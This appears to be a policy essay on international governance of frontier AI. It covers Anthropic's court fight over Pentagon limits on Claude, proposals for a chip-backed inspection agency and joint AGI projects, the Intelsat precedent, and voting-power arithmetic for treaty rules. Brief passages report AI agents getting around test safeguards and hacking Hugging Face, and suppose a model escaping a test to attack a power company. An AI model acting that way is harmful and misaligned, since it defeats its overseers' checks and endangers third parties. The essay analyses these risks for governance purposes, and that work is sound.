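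The department had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic went to two courts. On 27 August a federal judge in California permanently barred the administration from enforcing a set of measures against the company, ruling that they unconstitutionally punished protected speech, as CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* reports. The other case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on 25 September, two of three D.C. Circuit judges upheld Claude's exclusion from the department's supply chain.

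Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The court had not yet decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. Morse's reason was that the court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now the exclusion stands, and the department says it has stopped using Claude.

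Anthropic's refusal kept its model out of two kinds of work. The limits had a practical effect, since the judges found that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. But OpenAI quickly reached an agreement with the department without the constraints Anthropic had sought. The refusal drew public attention to both uses, but it did not protect people whom the army might target or watch with another company's model.

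The department had a serious argument against letting a supplier decide. A general cannot plan around a system that might refuse an order, and the people who decide what it will refuse are not elected. Emil Michael, a senior official there, wrote in a memorandum that Anthropic could alter Claude's safeguards and weights. He added that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a secret operation abroad, which made him doubt that the software would keep working. Anthropic called this a misunderstanding and said it had no remote "kill switch". The majority replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the department has to keep installing updates.

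The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the 2018 law had a narrower purpose. It covers people who may "sabotage" a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. She took this to mean deceptive and subversive acts, whereas Anthropic had openly enforced limits written into its contract. The majority's reading requires no bad motive, so any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's terms or risk the same label. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's complaint that this gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

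Henderson's worry is the more serious one for shared control. The army can buy from someone else if a supplier refuses a term, provided it has not become dependent on one product. But if the government can declare a supplier a security risk for refusing, other suppliers will hesitate to refuse anything. The majority found that the department acted because of the contract term, not Anthropic's views on regulation, but the threat to the next supplier is the same either way.

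The right to appeal also came too late to help. The 2018 law normally requires the department to give a company notice and a chance to reply before excluding it. Hegseth invoked an exception for urgent cases and heard Anthropic's objections afterwards. He had demanded the new terms, and he also made the finding against the company and denied its request for reconsideration on 3 June. The appeals court ruled 23 days after the deadline for removing Claude. The law allows no other court to review such decisions, so the ruling in California could not lift this exclusion. A better statute would require someone outside the department to approve an exclusion before it took effect, or let the supplier stay until a court had ruled, except in a genuine emergency.

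Congress could also have decided by law how the military may use AI. "Any lawful use" permits whatever the law does not forbid, and the main American rule on autonomous weapons is a departmental directive from 2012, which a defense secretary can rewrite. A statute could require a person to approve each strike, or require a warrant before officials use AI to search Americans' data in bulk. It would bind every supplier and the department itself, and an inspector general with access to the logs could check compliance. Congress might instead have authorized both of the uses that Anthropic rejected. The company could still have declined to sell, but it could no longer have argued that it was setting limits because elected lawmakers had not. The annual defense bill is the obvious place for such rules, because a president who vetoed them would also hold up the military's other legislation.

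## Sharing control among several governments

An American law on military AI would bind every supplier in the United States, but people in other countries would have no vote on it. American decisions can also cut off their access to AI, as happened in June 2026. The Trump administration, citing an unspecified national security concern, barred all non-Americans from Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by suspending the models for all its customers, as Chan (2026) reported in *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, said soon afterwards that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI".

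A treaty could guarantee Canada that access without giving it a say in how American developers train or release their models. Governments that want a say can choose among four forms of cooperation.

| Form | How it works | Decisions that leave national hands | Decisions that stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-making coalition | Governments agree on standards and enforce them at home | The minimum standard for testing and release | Whether a given model passes, and any penalty |
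| Inspection agency | International staff check whether countries and developers meet the standard | The finding that someone has broken the rules | Training, release and use within the rules |
| Project run by middle-sized powers | Countries other than the United States and China build frontier models together | Design, training and licensing of the joint models | Each member's own laws on using AI |
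| Joint project that includes the United States | Governments own the organisation that trains the leading models | Frontier training, the basic model specification, release and the handling of weights | Smaller models, and each member's own laws on using AI |

A coalition or an agency that the United States joined would restrict American developers, but American officials would still enforce the restrictions. A project run by middle-sized powers would have no control over American models. Only a joint project that included the United States would let governments share decisions about the leading models themselves, and it is also the hardest of these arrangements to set up.

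### Where diplomacy stands

Recent diplomacy has mostly concerned common rules. At a lunch during the G7 summit in France on 17 June 2026, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a US-led coalition to shape international standards for AI. Altman proposed an international forum for testing models. The leaders made no binding commitments (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*). Canada backed the coalition, although it had announced a plan that month to help middle-sized powers develop an alternative to the big AI companies. The two policies complement each other, since a country with a second supplier can bargain harder inside a US-led coalition.

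In September the initiative moved to the United Nations. Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which cites AI systems that got around testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities. That summer, AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during a test at OpenAI. At the launch, 22 leaders from 20 countries had joined the call (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that 21 countries and the European Commission had joined, and that they wanted compulsory testing and possibly an international oversight body. Altman and Amodei briefed the Security Council that week and supported common testing standards, but Trump rejected any international scheme to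 govern AI.

Without Washington, the signatories could still use access to their markets as leverage. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, urged every country to license AI systems and shut out companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements. A developer would then have to satisfy the coalition or lose its customers in those countries. Licensing would not cover models that a company uses only internally or sells only to the Pentagon. It would also hurt the countries that imposed it, because excluding an American model would leave their businesses in the same position as the June order did.

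The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (9 November 2026) describes building safe AI as a "common responsibility". That phrase does not commit any government to giving up control over a particular decision.

Trump and President Xi Jinping ended their September summit in Washington without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). But the United States and China set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to open a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes matching statements from both sides. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

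The channel shares no control, because each government keeps all the authority it had before, but it could still prevent a dangerous mistake. If a Chinese model escaped from a test and broke into an American power company, officials in Washington might mistake this for an attack by the Chinese army. A quick call could give them evidence that it was an accident.

### An inspection agency backed by chip controls

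A government that has accepted a common standard will want to know whether the others are keeping to it. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes four institutions that would build on one another. Each country would first regulate its own developers. An International AI Agency would then harmonise the rules and check compliance, a chip agreement would penalise countries that broke them, and eventually the United States and its allies would train frontier models together.

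Belfield's proposed agency would copy the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets safeguards for nuclear material, inspects nuclear sites and promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy. It would set standards for training frontier AI models, monitor that training and help more countries benefit from AI. It would grow out of cooperation among national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models. It would not train models or approve releases itself.

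The agency's power would come from the chip agreement. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons allows exports of nuclear material only to countries that accept IAEA safeguards. Under Belfield's equivalent, members would sell large quantities of the best AI chips only to countries the agency had found compliant.

Suppose a Gulf state has bought 200,000 chips under the agreement, and the agency discovers that a company there has begun a frontier training run without the required risk assessment. The agency cannot stop the run, but it reports the breach, and the exporting countries hold back the next shipment. The 200,000 chips keep working, but newer ones will soon outclass them, so the government has a strong reason to make the company stop.

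Few countries would have to take part, because one to three companies dominate many steps in making AI chips, and those companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. By comparison, each item on the main list of nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

The same concentration makes the scheme hard to enforce against the United States. If Washington broke the rules, Taiwan and the Netherlands would have to withhold chips and chipmaking machines from the country that protects them. Belfield also assumes that better models will keep needing more compute, and acknowledges that big improvements in algorithms would weaken his case. An agency might also be slow to develop inspection rules. The IAEA was founded in 1957 but had no model agreement on inspections until the early 1970s, and at that pace an AI agency founded in 2027 would not have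 one until about 2040.

### A project run by middle-sized powers

In a blueprint published by an Oxford research group, Abecassis and colleagues propose a way for "bridge powers" to act without waiting for the United States. These countries have good researchers, data and some computing power, but too little of each to keep up alone. If they limit their use of American or Chinese AI to avoid dependency, they risk falling behind economically and militarily. Abecassis and colleagues argue that they can avoid both dependency and falling behind only by building frontier models together.

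The economic argument for sharing is that a model costs the same to train however many countries use it. The blueprint projects that the computing cluster for a leading model will cost $20.6 billion in 2028. If ten countries split that, each would pay about $2.1 billion, although salaries and later clusters would add a great deal.

Cost could decide whether the plan is possible, and estimates of it vary widely. The blueprint estimates that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028 and that this will multiply by 2.4 each year, which implies $38 billion in 2030. Belfield's range for 2030 is $10 billion to $100 billion. Forethought, which favours a project that includes the United States, expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. A group of middle-sized countries could afford the blueprint's figure but probably not Forethought's.

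The compute gap is also large. The European Union plans five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. If each chip matched an H100, 500,000 chips would be about 2.5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, far less than OpenAI alone was using. Abecassis and colleagues argue that the project doesn't need to match American spending, because companies such as DeepSeek and Mistral came close to the frontier while spending less. They suggest that it focus on new methods and on reliability, which banks and hospitals need before they can use AI widely.

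They also count on researchers returning to their home countries. Of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers, 87 come from or work in a country other than the United States or China. But this figure includes people who left for California long ago, so it measures how many might feel some tie to the project, not how many would move.

Member governments would supervise the project, while appointed managers would run it from a few central sites. Members could contribute money, compute, data or staff. The founders would decide together whether to license the models, run them centrally or publish them. The members' differing interests would make it harder for any one member to withhold the technology from the rest.

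The project would still need American-designed chips, as acknowledged in the blueprint, so a president could hold it back with an export order. Its main value to members might be the ability to refuse bad terms from Washington. With a joint model, even one a few months behind the frontier, Canada could have done this, and Canadian companies could have kept working through the June suspension. But members would have no control over the American models that their rivals and their own citizens kept using.

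### What happened at Intelsat

The United States has shared control of an important technology before, when it could have kept that control to itself. It did so through Intelsat, an international organisation that owned and ran the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how Intelsat worked and what an AI project could borrow from it.

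In 1961 the United States was losing the space race but led the world in communications satellites. President Kennedy wanted a quick success, and officials hoped that a network covering poor countries would draw them away from the Soviet Union. AT&T was planning a private network that would mainly serve rich countries. In August 1962 Congress instead created COMSAT, a private company with three presidential appointees among its 15 directors, and told it to build a global system with other nations.

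The American government kept the negotiations small and avoided the United Nations, where it expected the Soviet Union to stall and poor countries to demand equal votes. European governments considered building a rival system, found that they lacked the technology, and bargained as a bloc. The Americans brought in Canada, Japan and Australia to balance the Europeans.

These countries signed interim agreements in August 1964, two years after Congress acted. Members contributed capital and paid to use the satellites. In return they received a share of the profits, free access to the technology and the right to run their own ground stations. Each country's share of the vote was based on its expected use of the network, which gave the United States 60.1%, though important decisions also needed some allied votes. COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies to build it. The first satellite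 launched in April 1965, and by 1969 the network covered the world, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

In return for its early dominance, the United States had promised to renegotiate the terms. Talks opened in February 1969, and a compromise from Japan and Australia became the basis for a final text in 1971, which took effect in February 1973. The new settlement capped the American share at 40% regardless of how much the country used the network, transferred management from COMSAT to Intelsat by 1979, and made it easier for members to set up regional systems.

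Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for over a decade. Then regional satellites and, in the 1990s, fibre-optic cables took much of its business. Competition forced it to cut prices in rich countries, and its rules against price discrimination meant that poor countries got the cuts too. With the Cold War over, the United States had less reason to spend money on goodwill, and other rich members had also lost interest. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

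Several features would suit an AI project. A small group can agree on interim terms quickly and leave the hardest questions for later. A dominant country can control daily business while its allies get a say in major decisions. Private contractors can do the technical work. Governments can also steer a technology early in its development, as the Americans did when they chose high-orbit satellites over the system AT&T preferred. The high-orbit satellites could serve poor countries with cheap ground stations.

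Other features of the 1960s no longer hold.

| | Satellites in the 1960s | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Nobody could copy a satellite in orbit | Anyone who obtains the weights can copy them |
| Who led development | Governments did much of the research and controlled the rockets | Private companies lead and own most of the chips |
| What the United States needed from allies | Ground stations and radio frequencies | Chips, chipmaking machines and researchers |
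| Military use | Important, but armies built separate systems | Greater, and often in the same models that civilians use |
| American lead | Everyone expected it to shrink | It may grow |

The biggest difference between sharing AI and sharing satellites through Intelsat is that AI models can be copied. A country that quarrelled with Intelsat could leave, but the satellites stayed in orbit under the same management, and a rival would have needed its own rockets. An engineer who copies a model's weights has the entire product, so a shared AI project would have to protect its models from its own members as well as from outsiders.

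The promise to renegotiate may also be worth less. In 1964 both sides expected Europe to catch up, so the Europeans could count on bargaining from a stronger position later. If AGI gave its owner a lasting advantage, the United States would need its allies less by the time the new talks began.

### MacAskill's plan for a joint project

In January 2026, William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, built on this history with a plan he calls "Intelsat for AGI". He sets out a draft treaty in plain English but warns that many of the details are probably wrong.

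The nine founding members would be the five countries in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries essential to the supply of advanced chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Taiwan matters even more to that supply, but MacAskill leaves it out to improve the chances that China will join. Any other government could become an ordinary member by investing and accepting the rules. Very large companies could also invest, but they would not get votes.

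The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. The project would sell 23% in stages to other investors, which would help pay for successive training runs. All countries that complied with the rules would share the last 10%, half of it divided equally and half according to population.

This would be a small income for a poor country. If 180 countries with nearly all the world's people qualified, and the project made a profit of $1 trillion in one year, Nigeria would receive about 0.17%, or $1.7 billion, roughly $7 for each Nigerian. The American stake would bring in $520 billion, or about $1,500 for each American, though the United States, unlike Nigeria, would have had to invest for its share.

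The project would hire one or more existing developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and would own the models they produced. It would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than the developers would otherwise attempt, to secure a clear lead and make the contracts attractive. Half the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The founding countries would control off switches for the data centres and, if the technology allowed, hold separate parts of the encrypted weights.

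Members would have to stop frontier training that competes with the project. The draft treaty forbids them to train a model with more than 10<sup>27</sup> arithmetic operations unless the project approves and can verify that the model will not gain the ability to automate much of AI research. A company in a member country could still train a large model for a use such as medicine if the project gave permission. The project could change the limit on operations as algorithms improved.

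Countries outside the project would be "in good standing" if they respected the same limit and did not attack members. Besides their share of the equity, they could buy access to the project's models and trade in AI products. Members could also buy the most advanced chips. Members would promise not to use AI to violate the sovereignty of countries in good standing. An outside country that refused these terms would lose all AI-related trade.

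MacAskill favors the plan mainly because a project with no close rival could slow down. If its models began to improve themselves rapidly, it could pause for a few months to test them without fear that a competitor would overtake it. It could also hold back dangerous uses and develop helpful ones first. He would accept AGI arriving earlier in exchange for this control.

His second aim is to keep any one country from controlling systems far more capable than people. He prefers a coalition of democracies because each government would fear domination by the others and so insist on checks. A single elected leader might want to become a dictator, but it is much less likely that most of the leaders in a coalition would. He thinks the coalition would be easier to set up than a project under the United Nations and would avoid deadlock in the Security Council, though it would have less legitimacy.

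He holds this view tentatively. No government has run anything like it, and he worries that the members would make slow or bad decisions and that the project would concentrate power more than well-regulated private companies do. Forethought describes the plan as unfinished work that it does not currently intend to continue.

### Three plans compared

Belfield's fourth institution is also a joint project, but it gives allies far less control. He models it on the F-35 fighter program, in which several allies share the costs with the United States and receive different levels of access depending on what they contribute. He expects the United States to make the decisions after notifying and consulting its allies, because voting might lead to gridlock or leave the United States outvoted.

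| | Abecassis and colleagues | Belfield | Forethought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Middle-sized powers | The United States, allied democracies and companies | Nine founders, then any country that invests and accepts the rules |
| Who decides | The members together | Washington, after consulting allies | Washington on most matters, with allied consent on major ones |
| Rival frontier training | Continues | Loses access to the newest chips | Needs the project's permission |
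| China | Outside | Outside, with agreements later | Welcome as an ordinary member |

Allies in Belfield's project would have influence but not control, because the United States could go ahead despite their objections. Belfield thinks their threat to leave would restrain the Americans. That threat would be strongest at the start, when the project still needed Dutch machines and Korean memory chips, and weaker once it had its data centres and a trained model. Allies under MacAskill's proposal would be in a better position, because their consent to major decisions would still count after the chips had arrived.

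Belfield compares his project with a private and a purely national one on seven qualities. He ranks it first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding rivalry and preventing misuse, second for security, and last for feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements, and the low ranking for feasibility could matter more than all the others.

### What would bring Washington in

Neither joint project can begin unless an American government wants it. MacAskill suggests several reasons it might. Allies would share the cost, contribute researchers and guarantee the United States priority access to chips. Some of the best American engineers might also be more willing to work under strict security for an international project than for a purely national one.

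The allies could also threaten to withhold chips or chipmaking machines, close their markets to American AI, forbid their citizens to work on American projects or build a rival system. MacAskill wants them to form a coalition before they approach Washington, much as the Europeans negotiated together over Intelsat. The middle-sized powers' project could therefore be a step towards a joint project as well as a substitute for one.

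Some of these threats are hard to believe. The Netherlands, which signed the September call for control, is home to ASML, the only company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. But a Dutch embargo would cost ASML much of its business and invite American retaliation. Japan and South Korea rely on American forces for their defence, and Belfield doubts that Britain or France could replace that protection. MacAskill replies that the threats need not be very credible, because the allies would be asking for little and the United States would keep control of most decisions.

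MacAskill argues that if American leaders expect AI to matter about as much as electricity did, the main attraction of sharing control will be sharing the costs. If they expect AI to start improving itself very quickly, other countries will probably expect the same and might take much greater risks to avoid being left powerless. Trump's speech at the United Nations suggests that neither argument has persuaded him so far. MacAskill argues for drafting a treaty now because a shock could suddenly change political opinion, and governments would then turn to whatever plan was ready.

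### The people left out

The nine founding countries have about 760 million people, or 9% of the world's population. The plan would offer the other 91% a little income and a promise that nobody would use AI against their country. An ordinary member would need to provide more than 1% of the investment to get a seat on the board. If the project raised $1 trillion, a seat would cost over $10 billion, which is more than many African governments spend in a year.

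MacAskill concedes the injustice, but Intelsat provides some support for starting small, because its 1973 settlement created an assembly in which every member country had one vote. His draft similarly calls for permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. But poor countries would be relying on the founders to give up power just after it had become most valuable. A fairer draft would guarantee poor countries some rights from the start, such as a vote on the rule that decides who is in good standing. Under the current plan, the project's members would decide which countries are in good standing, and a country facing exclusion from AI trade could vote on the decision only if it had invested.

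### China's place

Belfield excludes China from both the agency and the project he proposes, mainly because of the risk of espionage. But China is the country best able to defy the project, and if a coalition of its rivals openly sought a monopoly on AGI, China would have strong reasons to race, steal the weights or threaten the data centres.

MacAskill would let China join, but on terms it would probably find hard to accept. China would need permission for its largest training runs from an organisation in which the United States held most of the equity. In return, it could buy the advanced chips that American export controls now block. This is a substantial offer, but the United States would have to abandon controls it has spent years tightening.

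An arms-control agreement with China might be more realistic than Chinese membership in a joint project. Belfield suggests that a joint project could show China the results of its risk assessments, with sensitive details removed, and could even admit inspectors. The United States and the Soviet Union had little trust in each other, but they verified the arms-control treaties of the early 1970s with satellites and intelligence when the Soviet Union refused to admit inspectors. Under a similar agreement, China and the United States would each keep control of their own AI but have evidence that the other was respecting a limit. The new incident channel could carry the first notices of large training runs.

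### A joint monopoly

A joint project without rivals could pause, but nobody would be left to check it. Belfield concedes that his plan would take the world "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one". He answers that rising costs are already reducing the number of developers, so the choice may be between a joint monopoly and a private one. But the private monopoly is a forecast, and several American companies still compete closely for the lead.

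A monopoly shared among nine governments is still unsafe if one of them can make most of the decisions alone. Under MacAskill's plan, a president who already controlled the American government would also have a majority on ordinary business in the only organisation allowed to train frontier models freely. Decisions that the treaty listed as major would need the allies' consent, but a determined president could act through the others, such as appointments and budgets. A member that objected could leave, but it would then have to stop frontier training or lose its AI trade.

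The governments would also have the same financial reason to approve releases as any government that owned shares in a developer. Hiring several developers would let one company's engineers examine another's work, but the same governments would pay all the companies.

A narrower ban would let companies keep competing in most of the market. Another note in Forethought's series proposes that an international project restrict only the most dangerous abilities, above all the ability to carry out AI research, and leave companies free to develop others, such as forecasting. According to the note, it is unclear whether this is technically possible. It may not be, because the skills that make a model good at programming also make it useful for AI research.

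Governments could also wait until they had stronger evidence that a monopoly was necessary. The same series outlines a convention that would take effect when AI crossed agreed capability thresholds. The United States would then pause frontier development for a month while countries drafted treaties on the problems ahead. This would preserve competition for longer, but a month is very little time to negotiate treaties. The first Intelsat agreements took two years, and the permanent ones took four years from the opening of talks.

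## Setting votes, vetoes and emergency powers

When governments that share an AI project disagree about whether to train, release or stop a model, the voting rule determines who gets their way and what happens if nobody does. In MacAskill's plan for a joint project, the United States would hold 52% of the equity, and votes would be proportional to equity. At the start of the project, one clause would determine whether the United States could make every major decision alone or would need the support of five allies.

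### Weighted votes and special majorities

Under the simplest voting rule, each member has one vote and a majority wins. Weighted voting gives some members more votes than others, usually because they contribute more money or use the service more. A special majority requires a larger share of the votes, such as two-thirds. Unanimity gives every member a veto. An organisation can combine these rules and apply stricter ones to more important decisions.

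In the decades after the Second World War, about 45% of international organisations used majority voting, 35% unanimity and 20% weighted voting, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026). A higher voting threshold slows decisions, because more members have to agree, but makes it harder for a majority to exploit the others. Countries that expect to be in the minority are therefore more willing to join an organisation with a high threshold.

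Powerful countries tend to insist on weighted votes. The United States stayed out of the International Seabed Authority, which licenses deep-sea mining, after failing to get them. Smaller rich countries sometimes accept very little weight. The Netherlands joined the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank with about 1% of the votes, and Britain with about 3%. Under MacAskill's plan, the United States' eight co-founders would each own just under 2% of the project if they split their 15% equally. Forethought thinks Western allies would probably accept weighted voting, but may be more comfortable with it in a bank than elsewhere.

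Many of these organisations rarely hold formal votes. The board of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, tries to reach a consensus, and Intelsat's members settled most questions unanimously. But everyone involved knows who would win a vote, so a country that can't block a proposal has little to bargain with.

### Why a share of votes is not a share of power

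In the 1960s, two counties in New York State wanted to give each town's representatives votes roughly in proportion to the town's population. The state's highest court, the New York Court of Appeals, refused to approve the plans without proof that they were fair. In *Iannucci v. Board of Supervisors* (1967), the court explained that a representative with 60% of the votes has 100% of the voting power whenever a simple majority is enough. A representative with 5% of the votes might never be able to change a result.

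The court drew on the work of John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, whose index measures how often a member's vote turns a losing group into a winning one. To calculate it, list every group of members that could pass a measure by voting for it. A member is decisive in a winning group if the group would lose without that member's votes. If s<sub>i</sub> is the number of winning groups in which member i is decisive, and there are n members, the member's Banzhaf index is:

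B<sub>i</sub> = s<sub>i</sub> / (s<sub>1</sub> + s<sub>2</sub> + … + s<sub>n</sub>)

The members' indices add up to 100%. Dividing s<sub>i</sub> instead by 2<sup>n−1</sup>, the number of ways the other members can vote, gives the chance that member i would decide the outcome if all the others voted by coin toss.

*Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (Gelman, Katz and Bafumi, 2004) gives an example with four members who have 12, 9, 6 and 2 votes. A majority is 15 of the 29 votes. Any two of the three larger members can reach it, but the smallest member can never change the result, since even 12 and 2 add up to only 14. Each of the larger members is decisive in four winning groups, so the member with 6 votes has as much power as the one with 12. Each of these three has a power index of 33%, and the smallest member has an index of zero.

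### MacAskill's rule in numbers

Most decisions in MacAskill's project would need a simple majority of the votes. The United States would hold a majority by itself, so its index for these decisions is 100% and every other member's is zero. According to a footnote in Forethought's *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, MacAskill accepts this because he assumes that the project cannot work without the United States and that the US government would not settle for less influence.

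Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and also the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, which means six of the nine. Forethought lists the main ones:

- choosing the company that develops the models
- setting limits on the model specification
- deploying a model, releasing its weights or handing the commercial rights to a company
- excluding a willing member, or deciding whether an outside country is in good standing
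- enforcing the project's agreements and amending the treaty.

The list does not include starting a training run, using a model for AI research or shutting a model down. The United States could therefore make these decisions alone, unless the project's safety policy restricted them. Adopting that policy would take two-thirds of the votes.

Suppose only the founders have votes at first. The United States has 52 of the 67 percentage points they hold, or 78% of the votes, and each ally has about 2.8%. The United States can therefore meet the two-thirds threshold alone and block any proposal it opposes. The count of founders limits its power to pass proposals, because it has to persuade five of its eight allies.

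There are 56 ways to choose five allies out of eight, 28 to choose six, 8 to choose seven and one to choose all eight, which makes 93 winning groups. The United States is decisive in all of them. An ally such as Japan is decisive only when exactly four of the other seven allies have agreed, which can happen in 35 ways. The total for all nine members is 93 + (8 × 35) = 373, so the American index is 93/373, or 25%, and each ally's is 35/373, or 9%.

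By this index, the United States has 78% of the votes on major decisions but only 25% of the power, and its allies share the other 75%. The index overstates the allies' strength in one respect. The United States can block any major decision alone, while it takes four allies to block one, and the allies can never pass anything against American wishes.

The allies' power depends entirely on counting founders as well as votes, but the draft treaty attached to the plan requires only two-thirds of the votes for a major decision. The United States, with 78% of the votes, could therefore choose the developer, release a model's weights and rewrite the treaty without any ally's support.

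### Counting all the equity

Outsiders would hold the other 33% of the equity, made up of the 23% for sale and the 10% reserved for countries in good standing. Because companies get no votes, any equity they bought would raise the American share of the votes. It is less clear whether the reserved 10% would carry votes, because the draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members only.

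Suppose the 10% carries no votes and countries buy the entire 23%. That leaves 90 voting points, so a two-thirds majority requires 60. The United States and any five allies have at least 61.4, so they still win without help. The new investors hold 26% of the votes, but their index is zero because their votes can never change the outcome.

If the 10% also carries votes, the threshold rises to 66.7 points. The United States and five allies then fall short without votes from the outsiders. If no outsiders join them, the United States needs all eight allies, for a total of exactly 67 points. If the outsiders vote as a single bloc, 94 combinations of members can win. The United States is decisive in all 94, the bloc in 92 and each ally in 36.

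| Who has votes on major decisions | US share of votes | Outsiders' share of votes | US power | Each ally's power | Outsiders' power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders only | 78% | none | 25% | 9% | none |
| Founders and countries that buy the 23% | 58% | 26% | 25% | 9% | 0% |
| All equity, with outsiders as one bloc | 52% | 33% | 20% | 8% | 19% |

The outsiders would find it hard to vote as a bloc. If they voted separately, the United States and five allies would need only 5.3 of the outsiders' 33 points, so Washington could offer favours to a few large investors and ignore everyone else.

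### When members vote together

The Banzhaf index rests on the assumption that every combination of votes is equally likely, as if each member tossed a coin. Gelman and colleagues tested that assumption against American and European election results and rejected it. Their data come from elections rather than meetings of governments, but the assumption is hardly safer for nine governments, because several of them rely on American forces for their defence.

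Suppose the other four Five Eyes countries always vote with the United States. This bloc includes five of the nine founders, so it needs the support of only one of the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. If only founders vote, the bloc has an index of 79%, and each of the other four countries has about 5%.

Suppose instead that those four countries agree to vote as one, so that no major decision can pass without them. Their bloc and the United States then each have an index of 44%, and each of the remaining allies has 3%, even though the rule and the number of votes are the same. The index is useful for finding members who have no power and for comparing rules before anyone knows what the disputes will be, but it is a poor guide to who will win a particular vote. An ally deciding whether to join should also ask which governments would vote with it.

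### Vetoes at the United Nations and the IMF

The United Nations Security Council gives each of its 15 members one vote. A resolution passes if it gets at least nine votes and none of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) votes against it. The powerful countries insisted on the veto, while the small ones insisted on the high threshold. Forethought calls the result "gridlock by default".

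If every member of the UN Security Council votes yes or no, 848 of the 32,768 possible combinations of votes pass a resolution, or 2.6%. Each permanent member has a Banzhaf index of 16.7% and each elected member 1.7%. This index is a member's share of all the cases in which one member could change the result by switching its vote. Under MacAskill's rule for major decisions, with only the nine founders voting, 93 of 512 combinations pass, or 18%. If every founder had a veto, a decision would pass only when all nine voted yes, which is one combination, or 0.2%.

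The Council's permanent members can also use their vetoes to protect themselves, and the United States could do the same in MacAskill's project. Enforcing the agreements would be a major decision, which would need two-thirds of the votes and so could not pass without American support. If the project's inspectors found a secret training run in Texas, the United States could block any penalty.

When a World Trade Organization panel decides a dispute, the decision takes effect unless every member agrees to reject it, and the winner is unlikely to agree. An AI project could adopt the same rule for inspectors' findings, or bar the accused member from voting, to keep members from blocking findings against themselves. Either rule would give the inspectors a lot of power, so the project would need a careful way to appoint them.

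The IMF weights votes mainly by the size of each country's economy. Changes to its founding agreement, or to the quotas that determine the votes, need 85%. The United States is the only member with more than 15%, so it is the only one that can block these changes alone. But it has far less than half the votes, so it cannot pass anything by itself. MacAskill's plan would give the United States 52% of the votes, enough to pass ordinary decisions alone and to block major ones.

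The IMF also has trouble updating its voting weights. Forethought reports that China and Europe now have too few votes and the United States too many, and that the 85% threshold has blocked a correction. Founding members of an AI project would also be tempted to keep shares that no longer reflected their contributions. MacAskill would make the first treaty temporary, but the United States could veto its replacement. A safer treaty would include a new voting formula that takes effect automatically if the members fail to agree on another.

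The European Union limits its largest countries' power to veto. Most measures in its Council of Ministers need the support of 55% of member countries, representing 65% of the population. But a measure that misses the population target can still pass unless at least four countries vote against it, so the three largest can't block it by themselves. An AI project could likewise require at least two founders to block a major decision. Washington would be unlikely to accept this rule for decisions about model releases or weights, because it would lose its veto, but it might accept the rule for smaller matters such as admitting a new member.

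### What happens when a vote fails

A failed vote favours whoever prefers the status quo. If the founders cannot agree to release a model or halt a training run, the model stays unreleased and the run continues. The treaty therefore has to specify the default for each kind of decision, and the people who write those defaults may have more influence than those who vote later.

Intelsat limited how long members could block some decisions. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%, so at least some Europeans had to agree. According to Forethought, after 60 days without agreement, the requirement fell to 8.5% for budgets, contracts, launches and satellite design. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5% between them, so the Europeans could delay a launch for 60 days but could not stop it if those three sided with the United States.

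A similar rule would suit an AI project's budget, because its data centres need electricity even when the members disagree. It would be dangerous for decisions about handing over model weights, because a government that wanted a copy could refuse every compromise for 60 days and then need less support to get its way. Proposals to do something irreversible should fail for as long as the members remain divided.

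### Letting a few stop and requiring many to start

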